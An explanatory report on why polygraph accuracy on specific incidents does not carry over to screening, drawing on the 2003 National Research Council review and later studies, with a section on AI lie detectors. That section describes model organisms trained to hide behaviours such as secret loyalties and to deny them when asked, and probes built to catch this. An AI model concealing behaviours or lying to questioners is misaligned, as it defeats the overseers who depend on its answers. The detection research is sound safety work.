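# Why accuracy on targeted lie-detector tests does not carry over to screening: the polygraph record and the screening of AI systems

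## What a polygraph test measures and the two ways it is used

The polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Police in the United States use it on suspects in specific-incident tests, in which the examiner asks about one known event, such as a burglary. Police departments and national security agencies also use it to screen job applicants and serving staff, most of whom are not suspected of anything. In screening there is usually no known event to ask about, so examiners question the whole group about general kinds of wrongdoing.

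*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report written to advise the US government, concludes that specific-incident tests tell lying from truth at well above chance, and that screening tests are almost certainly less accurate. It adds that spies are so rare among government employees that even a better test than the polygraph would flag mostly innocent people. These are separate problems. A test that was as accurate on employees as on suspects could still produce mostly false alarms because spies are so rare, and a test could lose accuracy even in a population where lying is common. Both problems have come up again as researchers try to build lie detectors for AI language models.

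### The instrument and the examination

Sensors on the examinee's body send signals to the instrument, which records them on a chart. Older machines did this with several pens that moved across a strip of paper. The chart shows bodily responses, and practitioners do not claim that it shows lies directly. According to the National Research Council, they claim that certain responses are stronger during deception than at other times. One theory is that lying arouses the liar, the arousal causes a change in the body, the instrument records that change, and a scoring rule turns it into a judgement. The weakness of this theory is that fear of a false accusation can produce the same arousal as fear of detection.

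People also differ in how strongly their bodies react, so the size of a single response means little. The examiner therefore compares a person's responses to relevant questions, which deal with the matter at issue, with the same person's responses to comparison questions, which deal with something else. Under the most familiar scoring system, the examiner scores each comparison from +3 to −3 on each bodily measure and adds up the scores. In one version, a total below −3 counts as deception, a total above +3 counts as truthfulness, and anything from −3 to +3 is inconclusive.

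A polygraph test begins with an interview, which may last from half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner goes over the questions and often stages a demonstration, sometimes with a stacked deck, in which the examinee picks a card, denies having picked it, and watches the machine detect the lie. If a response on the real test looks suspicious, the examiner asks the examinee to explain it, and people sometimes admit things at this point.

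These admissions matter to an agency, but they are poor evidence that the chart can detect lies. According to the National Research Council, the FBI gave about 27,000 polygraph examinations to job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 of the applicants deceptive. Almost 4,000 of those applicants had admitted something, so the chart alone can account for only the rest. Even a fake lie detector can draw out admissions. In a 1978 experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi, students received advance information about a classroom test. Thirteen of the 20 students wired to a fake lie detector admitted it, compared with one of the 20 whom the experimenters simply asked. In this report, the accuracy of the polygraph means the accuracy of judgements from the chart.

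### Comparison questions and concealed information

Most tests use the comparison question format. In a burglary case, the relevant question is about the burglary, and a comparison question might be whether the examinee has ever stolen anything. In the probable-lie version, the examiner sets up the interview so that an innocent person will answer "no" to the comparison question and will most likely be lying. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the examinee to give a false "no" to a question such as whether they told even one lie in the first 20 years of their life.

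The reasoning is the same in both versions. An innocent person lies only on the comparison question and so should react to it at least as strongly as to the relevant one. A guilty person lies on both, has far more to lose on the relevant question, and should react more strongly there. Both predictions depend on which question worries the examinee more. An innocent suspect who expects the examiner to disbelieve a truthful denial may well react most to the question about the crime.

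The US Department of Energy screened its staff with the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, a directed-lie test. The test's relevant questions cover espionage, sabotage, unauthorised foreign contacts and unauthorised release of information.

The concealed information test instead looks for signs that the examinee recognises a fact. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask where the burglar got in and read out five possibilities: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony and a room on the second floor. Only the investigators and the burglar know which is right. An innocent person has no reason to react to one more than another, and so has about one chance in five of reacting most strongly to the true answer. The chance of doing so on all three of three such questions is one in 125, so someone who keeps reacting most strongly to the true details probably knows them.

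This format needs an event, and details of the event that have not leaked out. The National Research Council explains that it does not suit ordinary screening, because a security officer who wants to know whether anyone in a laboratory has ever spied has neither. Even without a particular crime in mind, investigators testing a large group for links to a known terrorist organisation may be able to use the format by asking about leaders or places that only members would recognise. Ordinary screening has to rely on comparison questions, or on an older format in which the comparison questions are neutral, such as whether today is Friday. The National Security Agency still used the older format when the committee reported.

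### A known event and a general question

The committee gives an example of a relevant question in a specific investigation: "Did you plant the bomb that exploded at location X on June 12?" One fact settles whether the answer is true, and the examinee knows that fact. Its example for screening is "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" This question covers a whole career, and the examinee has to decide what counts. It also resembles a comparison question, which is also about unspecified past misdeeds. Because the method depends on a contrast between relevant and comparison questions, some analysts have argued that this similarity makes lying harder to detect in screening.

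The two uses differ in the people tested as well as the questions. Suspects take a specific-incident test because other evidence already points to them, whereas employees take a screening test because of the jobs they hold.

Screening people before they are hired or given a security clearance adds a further difficulty, because the employer wants to know what applicants will do in a job they do not yet have. Most applicants have never seen the secrets they might leak, so the examiner can only ask about other past conduct, such as drug use. The employer must then assume that someone who lies about drugs is more likely to spy later. The National Research Council committee looked but found neither a plausible theory linking the two nor suitable evidence. It also knew of no study that compared employees' scores at hiring with their later security violations. Such a study could not include rejected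 applicants anyway, because they never get the chance to commit a violation or keep a clean record.

### Why the committee met

In 1998 US intelligence agencies had evidence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the Department of Energy's laboratories, and Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, came under suspicion. On 23 December Lee took a polygraph test for the department. Investigators were interested in particular meetings with Chinese scientists, but the questions were mostly general, such as whether Lee had ever committed espionage against the United States. The examiner found no deception. The following month the department's own supervisors reviewed the charts and could not reproduce that finding, and the FBI's polygraph unit considered the same charts inconclusive "if not deceptive". According to the National Research Council's account of the episode, the investigation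 later turned from the leaked secrets to Lee's handling of computer files.

In March 1999 the Department of Energy began its first polygraph screening programme, which covered about 800 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. That autumn Congress made screening a legal requirement and expanded it, then expanded it again a year later. Scientists at the weapons laboratories objected that the method had no sound basis. The department commissioned a review by the National Research Council, and in 2001 Congress told the department to redesign its programme in light of the review's findings.

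The committee, led by the statistician Stephen Fienberg, worked for 19 months. None of its members had done polygraph research before. Its task was to review the evidence on whether polygraph examinations are valid and reliable, "in particular for personnel security screening". This was difficult because nearly all the research it could find dealt with specific incidents.

### The measures of a test

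To define the terms, suppose that 100 suspects take a test and half of them are lying. The figures come from a hypothetical case in the National Research Council volume, scaled down from 10,000 suspects.

| | Lying | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as deceptive | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Passed | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of those tested who have the condition sought, here 50 in 100. Sensitivity, which AI papers call the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 40 of the 50 liars, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the test flags, here 8 of the 50 truthful people, or 16 percent. Because each of these two rates is calculated within a single group, changing the mix of liars and truthful people does not by itself alter either one.

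Two other measures are calculated from the people flagged, and these do depend on the mix. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which here is 40 of 48, or 83 percent. The false positive index is the number of innocent people flagged for each true case flagged, which here is 8 divided by 40, or 0.2.

A polygraph chart yields a score, and someone has to set the threshold, which is how strong the evidence of deception must be for the result to count as positive. If the examiner of these 100 suspects raises the threshold, the test flags 25 liars and about two truthful people. If the examiner raises it again, the test flags 10 liars and hardly ever flags a truthful person. Each time, the examiner misses more liars in exchange for fewer false accusations, while the charts and their power to separate the two groups stay the same.

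The committee chose the accuracy index, A, because it wanted a measure of accuracy that does not change with the threshold. A is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A is also the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, which is why AI papers call it AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

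The accuracy index describes how often a test would pick out the liar from two people of whom exactly one is lying. An examiner judges one person, who may or may not be lying, so the index is not the percentage of correct results. The test in the example has an index of 0.90, but it classifies 82 percent of the suspects correctly at the first threshold, 73 percent at the second and 60 percent at the third. Even if the examiner sets the threshold so that liars and truthful people are equally likely to get a correct result, an index of 0.90 means about 82 percent correct and an index of 0.80 only 72.5 percent.

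An examiner can also raise the percentage correct by calling hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out. In nine data sets from screening studies at the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, the share of tests without a verdict ranged from none to half. Balanced accuracy, which is common in AI research, is the average of sensitivity and the share of innocent cases correctly passed. Unlike the percentage correct, it is not affected by the base rate, but it still varies with the threshold.

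### The counterpart in AI

With AI, the examinee is a language model, and the worry is that it has a hidden dangerous behaviour, which is a tendency to do something harmful in certain circumstances that it does not disclose when asked. An AI lie detector uses a model's text, output probabilities or internal activity to judge whether the model is saying something it believes is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four in *Did you lie?*. In one, a second model reads the first model's written reasoning. Another uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on unrelated follow-up questions. The other two are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One of the probes resembles the polygraph, since the tester asks the model whether it has just lied and the probe reads its activity as it answers. Researchers lack a supply of real, highly capable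 models that conceal dangerous aims, so they use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them with 14 different behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. Such a model may still not be lying in the strict sense, because a liar must believe the opposite of what it says, and training may have taught the model only to repeat a false sentence. Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of the belief. One of their models, trained to believe that its user is a woman, uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but then denies having any information about the user's gender.

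## How accurate the polygraph is on a known incident

The National Research Council committee found 194 studies that compared polygraph results with the truth, but only 57 were sound enough and reported enough data to estimate accuracy. To qualify, a study had to include both guilty and innocent people, establish who was guilty without relying on the polygraph, and keep the people who scored the charts from knowing who that was. Most of the 57 were still weak. Committee members rated how well each study's design ruled out bias (its internal validity) from 1 (best) to 5, and only 18 percent averaged 2 or better.

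### Mock crimes and police files

Laboratory researchers need to know for certain who is lying, so they usually stage a crime. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from a university in Krakow. Thirty-nine people, mostly students and staff, each chose a sealed envelope, and 20 of them found instructions for a theft. Those 20 put on a black cap and latex gloves, took a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered the lecturer's office, logged into the lecturer's email, copied out some exam questions and left the copy in a black bag. The other 19 waited for 15 minutes and learned nothing about the theft. Everyone then took a polygraph test and an eye-tracking test, and the thieves tried to hide what they knew. Only the experiment's coordinator knew which participants had committed the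 theft.

That experiment used the concealed information test. Honts and Reavy tested the comparison question format in *The comparison question polygraph test*, using a mock crime and 250 paid participants. The examiner scored the charts without knowing which participants were guilty.

The 52 laboratory datasets in the National Research Council review cover 3,099 examinations, and half of the datasets have 48 people or fewer. The examinees were mostly students, military trainees, other workplace volunteers and people recruited through employment agencies. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91. If the threshold is set so that the test is equally accurate for liars and truthful people, an index of 0.86 means that it classifies about 78 percent of each group correctly. The committee considered it highly implausible that luck or poor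 study design could explain results so much better than guessing.

The studies differed widely, however. Sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent among studies with a false positive rate of about 10 percent, and from about 64 to 100 percent at a false positive rate of 30 percent. Small samples explain some of this variation, but many of the differences were too large to be explained that way. The committee checked whether sample size, study quality or source of funding could explain them, and found no pattern. Newer studies did not report better results than older ones, and if anything reported worse ones. A police force that reads the median of 0.86 therefore has no good way to tell where its own examiners fall in this range.

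The test format made little difference to accuracy. The 13 datasets on concealed information tests had a median index of 0.88, and the 37 on comparison question tests had a median of 0.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. Supporters of the concealed information test argue that it has a stronger scientific rationale, but the committee called the evidence for its greater accuracy "suggestive but far from conclusive". Nearly all of that evidence comes from laboratories. The review *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* identifies only two published field studies of the format.

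In a field study, researchers take polygraph charts from real investigations and compare the results with later evidence, such as a confession or apparently definitive physical findings. Only seven such datasets, covering 582 tests, met the committee's standards. Their accuracy indexes ranged from 0.711 to 0.999. The committee could not statistically distinguish their median, 0.89, from the laboratory median.

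### Why the committee thought the figures too high

Failing the test in a mock crime has little consequence for the examinee, and it is unclear in theory which way this biases the results. Higher stakes could strengthen a liar's reaction to the relevant question, which would make real tests more accurate than laboratory ones. They could also make innocent suspects more afraid of a false accusation, and so produce more false positives. The National Research Council committee found only one laboratory study of specific-incident testing in which the result mattered to the examinees' lives outside the room, and that study was too small to help. One critic, the psychologist William Iacono, thinks laboratory studies overstate the test's accuracy. In *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (2001), he points out that an innocent volunteer has little reason to care about a staged theft and may well find a personal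 question about past misdeeds more disturbing, which is the pattern examiners score as truthful.

The committee's firmer reason for doubt was that medical tests have seldom done as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Polygraph laboratories, like those that develop medical tests, work under unusually good conditions. Their examiners are better trained than most, their equipment is better maintained, and the examinee takes the test right after the crime, before memory or emotion fades.

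Field studies avoid these problems but have a worse one. Researchers can use only the cases in which someone established the truth, and the polygraph result itself affects which cases those are. The National Research Council gives an example in which 300 guilty suspects take a test, and 200 fail and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67 percent. Police put more pressure on the suspects who fail, and 30 percent of them (60 people) confess, compared with 10 percent of those who pass (10 people). If nobody ever proves the guilt of the other 230, a researcher will find 70 confirmed guilty suspects in the files, 60 of whom failed the test, and will report a sensitivity of 86 percent. By a similar calculation, a true sensitivity of 80 percent would be reported as 92 percent.

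Police examiners also usually know something about the evidence before they begin. An examiner who expects a suspect to be guilty may conduct the interview in a way that makes the suspect react more strongly to the relevant question. If so, the chart partly reflects what the investigators already believed, and some of the test's measured accuracy comes from their detective work. Having someone else score the chart later does not remove this effect, because it is already in the recording. The National Research Council could not avoid the problem by choosing better studies, and it accepted field studies in which the scorers knew nothing about the case but the original examiners did.

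The committee was also uneasy about who paid for the research. Most of the money came from agencies that rely on the polygraph, and the committee heard, but did not investigate, allegations that some of them had suppressed unwelcome findings. It found little difference in results between studies with different funding sources. It concluded that the range from 0.81 to 0.91 most likely overstates the accuracy of specific-incident tests in real investigations, but it gave no corrected figure.

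### The dispute since 2003

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the studies published since the committee's report and found that the quality of the research had changed little. They hold that the committee's conclusions still stand: the comparison question test does better than chance, and its error rate is unknown. They reject the claims of the test's defenders that it is at least 90 percent accurate and that the committee's analysis supports them.

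*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) is the most thorough defence of the polygraph. It pools 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions, and 59 of the datasets appeared after the committee had finished collecting studies. The committee had excluded weak studies, but Honts and colleagues deliberately kept many of them to test whether features such as the setting or the examinees' motivation changed the results. They left out studies of broad pre-employment screening.

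Honts and colleagues measure accuracy with a correlation. They code each person as −1 if guilty and +1 if innocent, code each result as −1 for deceptive, 0 for inconclusive and +1 for truthful, and calculate how closely the two sets of numbers agree. An inconclusive result lowers the correlation, but by less than a wrong one does. The pooled correlation was 0.69, which they convert to an accuracy index of 0.91.

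Honts and colleagues took the 11 studies closest to the median and found that 86 percent of the verdicts were right, excluding inconclusive results. In the same studies, 10 percent of guilty people and 18.3 percent of innocent people got no verdict. If those people are counted, the test gave the right answer for between 70 and 77 percent of everyone who took it. Leaving out inconclusive results also raised the reported accuracy in the Krakow experiment. Celniak and colleagues report that the polygraph classified 88.2 percent of participants correctly, but this excludes five people about whom the expert could not reach a conclusion. The test was right about 30 of the other 34, and those 30 are 77 percent of all 39 participants.

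By its own account, the National Research Council committee included inconclusive results in its accuracy estimates, although Honts and colleagues say it ignored them. When a study reported inconclusive results as a third category, the committee calculated sensitivity and the false positive rate twice, first with the inconclusive cases on one side of the threshold and then with them on the other. It used both points to estimate the accuracy index.

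The two reviews report similar accuracy in laboratory studies. The experiments in the meta-analysis have a pooled correlation of 0.64, which converts to an index of about 0.88. The committee's median for the same format is 0.85. The field studies in the meta-analysis have a correlation of 0.76, which converts to about 0.95. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to believe the field studies.

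Honts and colleagues think that tests in real cases are more accurate than tests in experiments because real suspects care more about the outcome. Their data cannot separate this explanation from the effect of selecting cases by confession, because nearly all the highly motivated examinees were in field studies, and nearly all the field studies relied on confessions to establish the truth. The experiments did not rely on confessions, and among them accuracy was slightly higher in studies that gave examinees an incentive, but the difference was not significant.

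Selecting cases by confession can make a useless polygraph test look perfect. Iacono showed this in 1991 with an extreme hypothetical case, which Honts and Thurber quote in full in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). There are 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the polygraph is no better than a coin toss. The guilty suspect is tested first in half the cases, and the police stop testing as soon as someone fails. A fifth of the guilty suspects who fail then confess, and nobody else does. This produces 60 confessions, all from guilty people who failed. In 20 of those cases, the innocent suspect had already taken the test and passed. A researcher who collects the cases confirmed by confession will therefore have 80 charts, 60 from guilty suspects and 20 from innocent ones, and the test will have been right on all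 of them.

Blind rescoring would not expose the problem, because two examiners who read the same chart usually agree. Iacono cites a study of Canadian police files in which the agreement between the original and blind scores was 0.93. In that study, Patrick and Iacono tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph test and looking for confessions that emerged later in the investigation. The test had been right about only 57 percent of the suspects whom these confessions cleared. They could not calculate accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed. This is one study from one police force, but it comes closer than most to removing the bias, and its result for innocent people is far below 90 percent.

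Honts and Thurber reply in the American Polygraph Association journal that the thought experiment rests on assumptions that real investigations rarely meet. Many cases do not have exactly two suspects, police often go on testing after one suspect fails, and guilty people who pass sometimes confess later when new evidence turns up. They add that they know of no study in which the comparison question test did no better than chance. These are fair objections to the idea that the polygraph is worthless, but they are much weaker against the committee's milder example, which allows some guilty people to pass and then confess, and still raises the figure from 67 percent to 86 percent.

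The defenders also have data from *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002), which used a sample of 3,349 US Army examinations to compare guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators caught by other means. The polygraph detected both groups about equally well. This is evidence against a large difference in detection between confessors and other guilty people whose guilt came to light, but the critics are worried about guilty suspects who passed and were never caught, and neither group includes them.

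Honts and Thurber also cite a review of 215 wrongful convictions in which a polygraph had played some part. Before trial, 44 of the innocent defendants had passed a test and 23 had failed one. If the test were no better than chance, they argue, failures should be at least as common as passes. The figures are evidence that the test does better than chance, particularly because innocent suspects who pass may never go to trial and so would be missing from the review. Those missing cases also mean that the figures cannot give an accuracy rate. Taken at face value, they would mean that the test was right about innocent people only two times in three.

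The Israeli researcher Avital Ginton estimated accuracy without relying on confessions, using pairs of people who had both taken a test in the same case. If exactly one of the two must be lying, one result must be wrong whenever both pass or both fail, so the number of such pairs gives some indication of how often the test is wrong. Honts and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 for Ginton's study and 0.72 for a Chinese study that also used paired tests, about the same as for other field studies. In *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*, the critics Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) argue that the estimates cannot be trusted. In *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*, Ginton (2020) accuses them of misreading the data.

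A better field study would follow everyone who takes a test and establish who was guilty without using the test result. The National Research Council committee outlined one in which researchers would withhold the results so that nobody could act on them, and gather evidence on every examinee in the same way. It expected agencies that trust the polygraph to object that withholding the results was unethical. Almost two decades later, Honts and colleagues worked with 50 sets of field data and called the methods behind them "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant".

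## What the screening studies found and why general questions are harder

The 57 studies behind the National Research Council's accuracy estimates all dealt with specific incidents, although in four, the examiners followed a staged incident with broad questions like those in a screening interview. The council's committee also discussed three screening studies that did not meet its standards. It based its view of how well screening works mainly on these seven studies. In six of them, experimenters told people what to do or what to lie about, and the seventh tested real job applicants.

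### Soldiers and mock spies

In 1989 Gordon Barland, Charles Honts and Steven Barger reported three experiments for the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, which trains federal examiners. In the first, examiners from four agencies used their own agencies' screening formats to test people, some of whom had taken part in a mock crime. They missed 66 percent of the guilty, and the institute's *A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995) reports that they passed 97.2 percent of the innocent. Examiners who used the standard counterintelligence format with probable-lie questions caught 8 percent of the guilty, while those who used directed lies caught 48 percent.

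Part of this failure came from the way the experimenters counted results. An examiner who judged someone deceptive tried to get a confession and, if that failed, ran the test again. If the second chart looked truthful, the experimenters recorded the person as truthful. Reactions to a question tend to fade with repetition, so some guilty people whose first chart looked deceptive were probably counted as misses. The 66 percent figure is a poor measure of the first chart, but it may be a fairer measure of the whole procedure, because the experimenters copied the retesting from agency practice. Many of the examiners also objected to the wording of the questions, which was a flaw in the experiment. The questions asked about espionage "against the United States", which nobody in a mock crime had committed.

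*The Detection of Deception for Multiple Issues* (Barland, Honts and Barger, 1990) describes the second experiment in detail. Of 100 army trainees, 77 committed one, two or three mock crimes: stealing a classified document, photographing classified equipment and smashing a piece of it. The examiners flagged 57 of the 77, passed five and reached no verdict on the other 15, a much better result than in the first experiment. Of the 23 innocent trainees, 11 passed, three failed and nine got no verdict, but 23 people are too few for a reliable false positive rate. The third experiment retested some of the people from the first, so the National Research Council could draw little from it.

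The institute then developed the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which the Department of Energy later adopted. It asks two relevant questions at a time, while the older counterintelligence format asks four. To compare the formats, the institute recruited people through an employment agency near an army base in Alabama and had about a third of them act out a breach of security. Some passed on a stolen classified document. Others destroyed a document or disk, met a "German agent" in a parked car, or talked about classified information with a man who seemed to be fixing a window screen. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995) reports a smaller repeat of the experiment using only the new test. *Test of Espionage and Sabotage (TES) Expansion and Validation Study*, by Sheila Reed, a researcher at the institute, summarises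 a larger experiment she then ran with changes to the questions.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct, excluding inconclusive results. The last column includes innocent people who failed the test and were then dropped by the experimenters.

| Study and format | Guilty | Innocent | Innocent, dropped cases restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison study, older format, probable lies | 55.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
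| Comparison study, older format, directed lies | 58.6 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Comparison study, new test | 83.3 | 88.9 | 81.4 |
| Repeat study, new test | 83.3 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Reed's larger study, new test | 77.9 | 84.8 | below 80 |

When an innocent person failed, the examiner asked what might have caused the reaction. If two other examiners accepted the explanation, the experimenters left that person out of the main results. *A New Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Examination for Security Screening* (Reed, 1994) describes a student whose father was a high-ranking officer at the base. The student's Romanian roommate kept asking about its operations and wanted the student to get him in. The student reacted to the questions about unauthorised contact and disclosure. A real security programme would test many people with harmless worries like this, and each would count as a false positive.

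The National Research Council points out a further bias. Guilty participants were told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so an examiner who accused someone and heard no confession knew at once that the verdict was wrong. The examiner then had a reason to look for an explanation that would remove the error from the data. Nobody looked for similar reasons to exclude the guilty people whom the test caught.

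Only Reed's larger study met the committee's standards, and the committee calculated an accuracy index of 0.90 from it. The committee gives a sensitivity of about 85 percent and says that the test passed about 78 percent of innocent people, but Reed reported these two figures the other way round. On the simplest model of the curve, this swap does not change the index. However, Reed also excluded 13 of the original 199 innocent people for having a good explanation. With those 13 restored, the same model gives an index of about 0.87 at most, which is still as good as in the typical laboratory study of a specific incident.

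Reed's study also tested whether broader wording made the test less accurate. In the two earlier studies, the relevant questions contained the phrase "during this project", which tied them to the mock crime. Reed left the phrase out for half of the examiners. They caught 83.7 percent of the guilty, compared with 70.3 percent for the examiners who kept it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that general questions are harmless in real screening, because the mock crime was probably the only event that a question about espionage could bring to mind for these subjects. They were members of the public whom an agency had hired for a few hours, while an employee with 20 years of access to secrets has far more to think about.

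### Job applicants

Two pilot studies of pre-employment screening, by Raskin and Kircher (1990) and by Honts and Amato (1999), add little. Both were small and divided their examinees among more conditions than just lying and telling the truth. Their accuracy fell in the lowest quarter of the studies the National Research Council analysed.

The only data from real screening come from Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998), who studied 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's international airport. The examiners used the older format with neutral comparison questions and asked about traffic and felony convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana use in the past 30 days. The accuracy index was 0.81, again in the lowest quarter.

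This was real screening, but it had little in common with a search for spies. One question was whether the applicant had a felony conviction in Georgia, which leaves little doubt about the right answer. Liars were also common, as more than three-quarters of the applicants were found to have lied on at least one question. Public records and urine tests settled some answers, but in an unreported number of cases the evidence was a confession, which the polygraph test may have prompted. The committee left the study out of its accuracy estimates because the examiners judged the charts by general impression, without a scoring system, and other examiners might do better or worse.

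### How strong the case for lower accuracy is

These results do not show a clear fall in accuracy. In its summary, the National Research Council places the four simulations within the range of other laboratory studies of specific incidents. In its detailed chapter, it describes accuracy as generally lower in the screening studies, but calls this finding "not strongly supported". Both statements can be true because results for specific incidents vary so widely. About a quarter of the specific-incident studies scored below the Atlanta index of 0.81.

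The committee nevertheless concluded that accuracy in screening is "almost certainly lower". It reasoned that real screening involves more ambiguity, both for the person answering and for anyone trying to establish the truth. This is a good argument from how the test works, and one flawed field study is consistent with it, but it doesn't show how much lower the accuracy is. None of the seven studies measured how much accuracy drops for real employees when an examiner moves from a known event to general questions. Elsewhere in the same volume, the committee describes screening accuracy as likely to be "somewhat lower", which is closer to what the data can support.

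### Later claims for tests on several issues

In 2011 the American Polygraph Association published *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, to tell its members which techniques had research behind them. The survey analysed 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations. It estimated accuracy at 89 percent (margin of error 83 to 95 percent) for tests about a single event and 85 percent (77 to 93 percent) for tests that cover several separate issues. The ranges overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

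An examiner can ask a suspect about three burglaries in one sitting, so a test on several issues is not necessarily a screening test. The association's survey accepted studies that established the truth through confessions, strong forensic evidence or proof that no crime had taken place. Security screening seldom produces such evidence, so an employee who passes and is never caught may be honest or a spy. The 85 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to accuracy among thousands of employees under no particular suspicion. Near the end of the work, the association also relaxed its standard for screening. Techniques for criminal investigations had to reach 80 percent accuracy, and those for court evidence 90 percent, but a screening technique now had only to do significantly better than chance.

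Newer research has not filled the gap. In *Replication and Extension Study of Directed Lie Screening Test*, Nelson, Handler and colleagues (2012) had two experienced examiners rescore 49 examinations that used the Directed Lie Screening Test, the later name for the Test of Espionage and Sabotage. That sample is small compared with the almost 18,000 counterintelligence examinations the Department of Defense gave in the 1993 fiscal year alone. In 2020 the American Polygraph Association's journal published a study of tests with two, three and four questions, but it was a Monte Carlo study, which uses computer-generated scores. Such a simulation can compare scoring rules, but the researcher has to assume how liars and truthful people score. Honts and colleagues observe in their meta-analysis that most published polygraph research has focused on forensic uses.

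### Finding the question that drew the lie

When an examiner flags an employee, the question that produced the strongest reaction may be no guide to what to ask about next. It would have been useless in the experiment with the three mock crimes, where examiners could tell that a trainee was guilty of something but not what it was. Barland and colleagues found that the examiners judged guilty trainees deceptive on 36 percent of the crimes they had committed and 36 percent of the crimes they had not. If inconclusive results are counted as failures, only a third of the verdicts on individual crimes were right.

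The comparison study of the espionage formats gave a better result. Of 32 guilty people caught with the older formats, 19 reacted most strongly to the question about what they had done. Guessing among the four questions would have been right for about eight. Eight of the 13 mismatches came from people who had acted out espionage, and six of those eight reacted most to the question about giving classified material to an unauthorised person. They had acted out espionage by passing on a stolen classified document, so that question described what they had done about as well as the espionage question did.

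The National Research Council still counts this study as a negative result, along with the experiment on the three crimes. It contrasts them with the Atlanta study and a 1998 study by Kircher and colleagues, in which examiners had some success at identifying the false answers. The Atlanta questions concerned separate, checkable facts, which may have made the task easier.

If an examiner cannot tell which answer was false, the follow-up interview may cover the wrong topic. A spy who reacts to a question about foreign contacts might admit to an unreported friendship, satisfy the examiner and go back to work. The committee therefore advises agencies to train examiners to treat a strong reaction as a possible sign of deception on any of the questions. It also sees a deeper problem in the method's assumption that a lie produces a stronger reaction than a truthful answer from the same person.

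The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's own explanation does not rely on that assumption. The Institute holds that the test measures how significant each question is to the person, not deception or guilt, and that lying is only the most probable reason for a relevant question to be significant. If this is right, a good test question gives an innocent person no reason to react.

### Why general questions are harder

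An innocent person can immediately dismiss a question about a known event. In the experiment with the three mock crimes, one relevant question was "Did you photograph that classified equipment?" and one comparison question asked whether the trainee had ever violated anyone's trust. An innocent trainee had only the comparison question to worry about. If the relevant question becomes "Have you ever disclosed classified information?", an honest person has to search years of memory to answer either question. As the questions become more alike, the difference between the person's reactions to them shrinks, and random variation in breathing or sweating can more easily change the result.

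Directed lies may reduce this overlap, because the examiner can choose trivial comparison questions, such as whether the examinee has ever broken a minor traffic law. But the relevant question is still vague. The National Research Council gives the example of an employee who goes to the bathroom without turning on the secure screen saver on a classified computer. The employee has to decide whether that was a security violation before deciding whether to admit it. Someone with a strict conscience may feel that a truthful "no" is a lie, while someone who has convinced themselves that a real breach didn't count may deny it calmly. The examiner can explain what the question covers, but can't resolve a doubt that the examinee doesn't mention.

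The agencies have a similar difficulty. The committee saw no sign that any of them had clear and stable criteria for a correct answer to a security screening question. Suppose an examinee reacts to the espionage question and then admits taking a manual home. One official could count the test result as correct because the person was hiding something, while another could count it as a false positive because the person wasn't a spy. Until an agency decides how to count such cases, it cannot say how accurate its screening is.

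Mock screening removes these doubts. Every guilty participant has just done one memorable thing, every innocent participant knows they have not, and the experimenter knows who did it. The committee expected this to reduce random variation in people's reactions and so make the simulations more accurate than real screening.

The number of questions may also matter. The institute suggested that four relevant questions divide an examinee's attention and weaken the reaction to any one of them. This would explain why the new test caught 83.3 percent of the guilty in the comparison study, while the older formats caught fewer than 60 percent, but the new test also differed in its interview, question order and scoring. A field study by Raskin and colleagues (1988) found that accuracy fell as the number of issues rose. But in the experiment with the three mock crimes, separate tests for each crime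 worked no better than one combined test. The institute questioned that result after finding that the gaps between the separate tests were only about a minute longer than the pauses within a test. The examiners may also have gone over all three crimes at the start, which would have kept the trainees thinking about all of them throughout.

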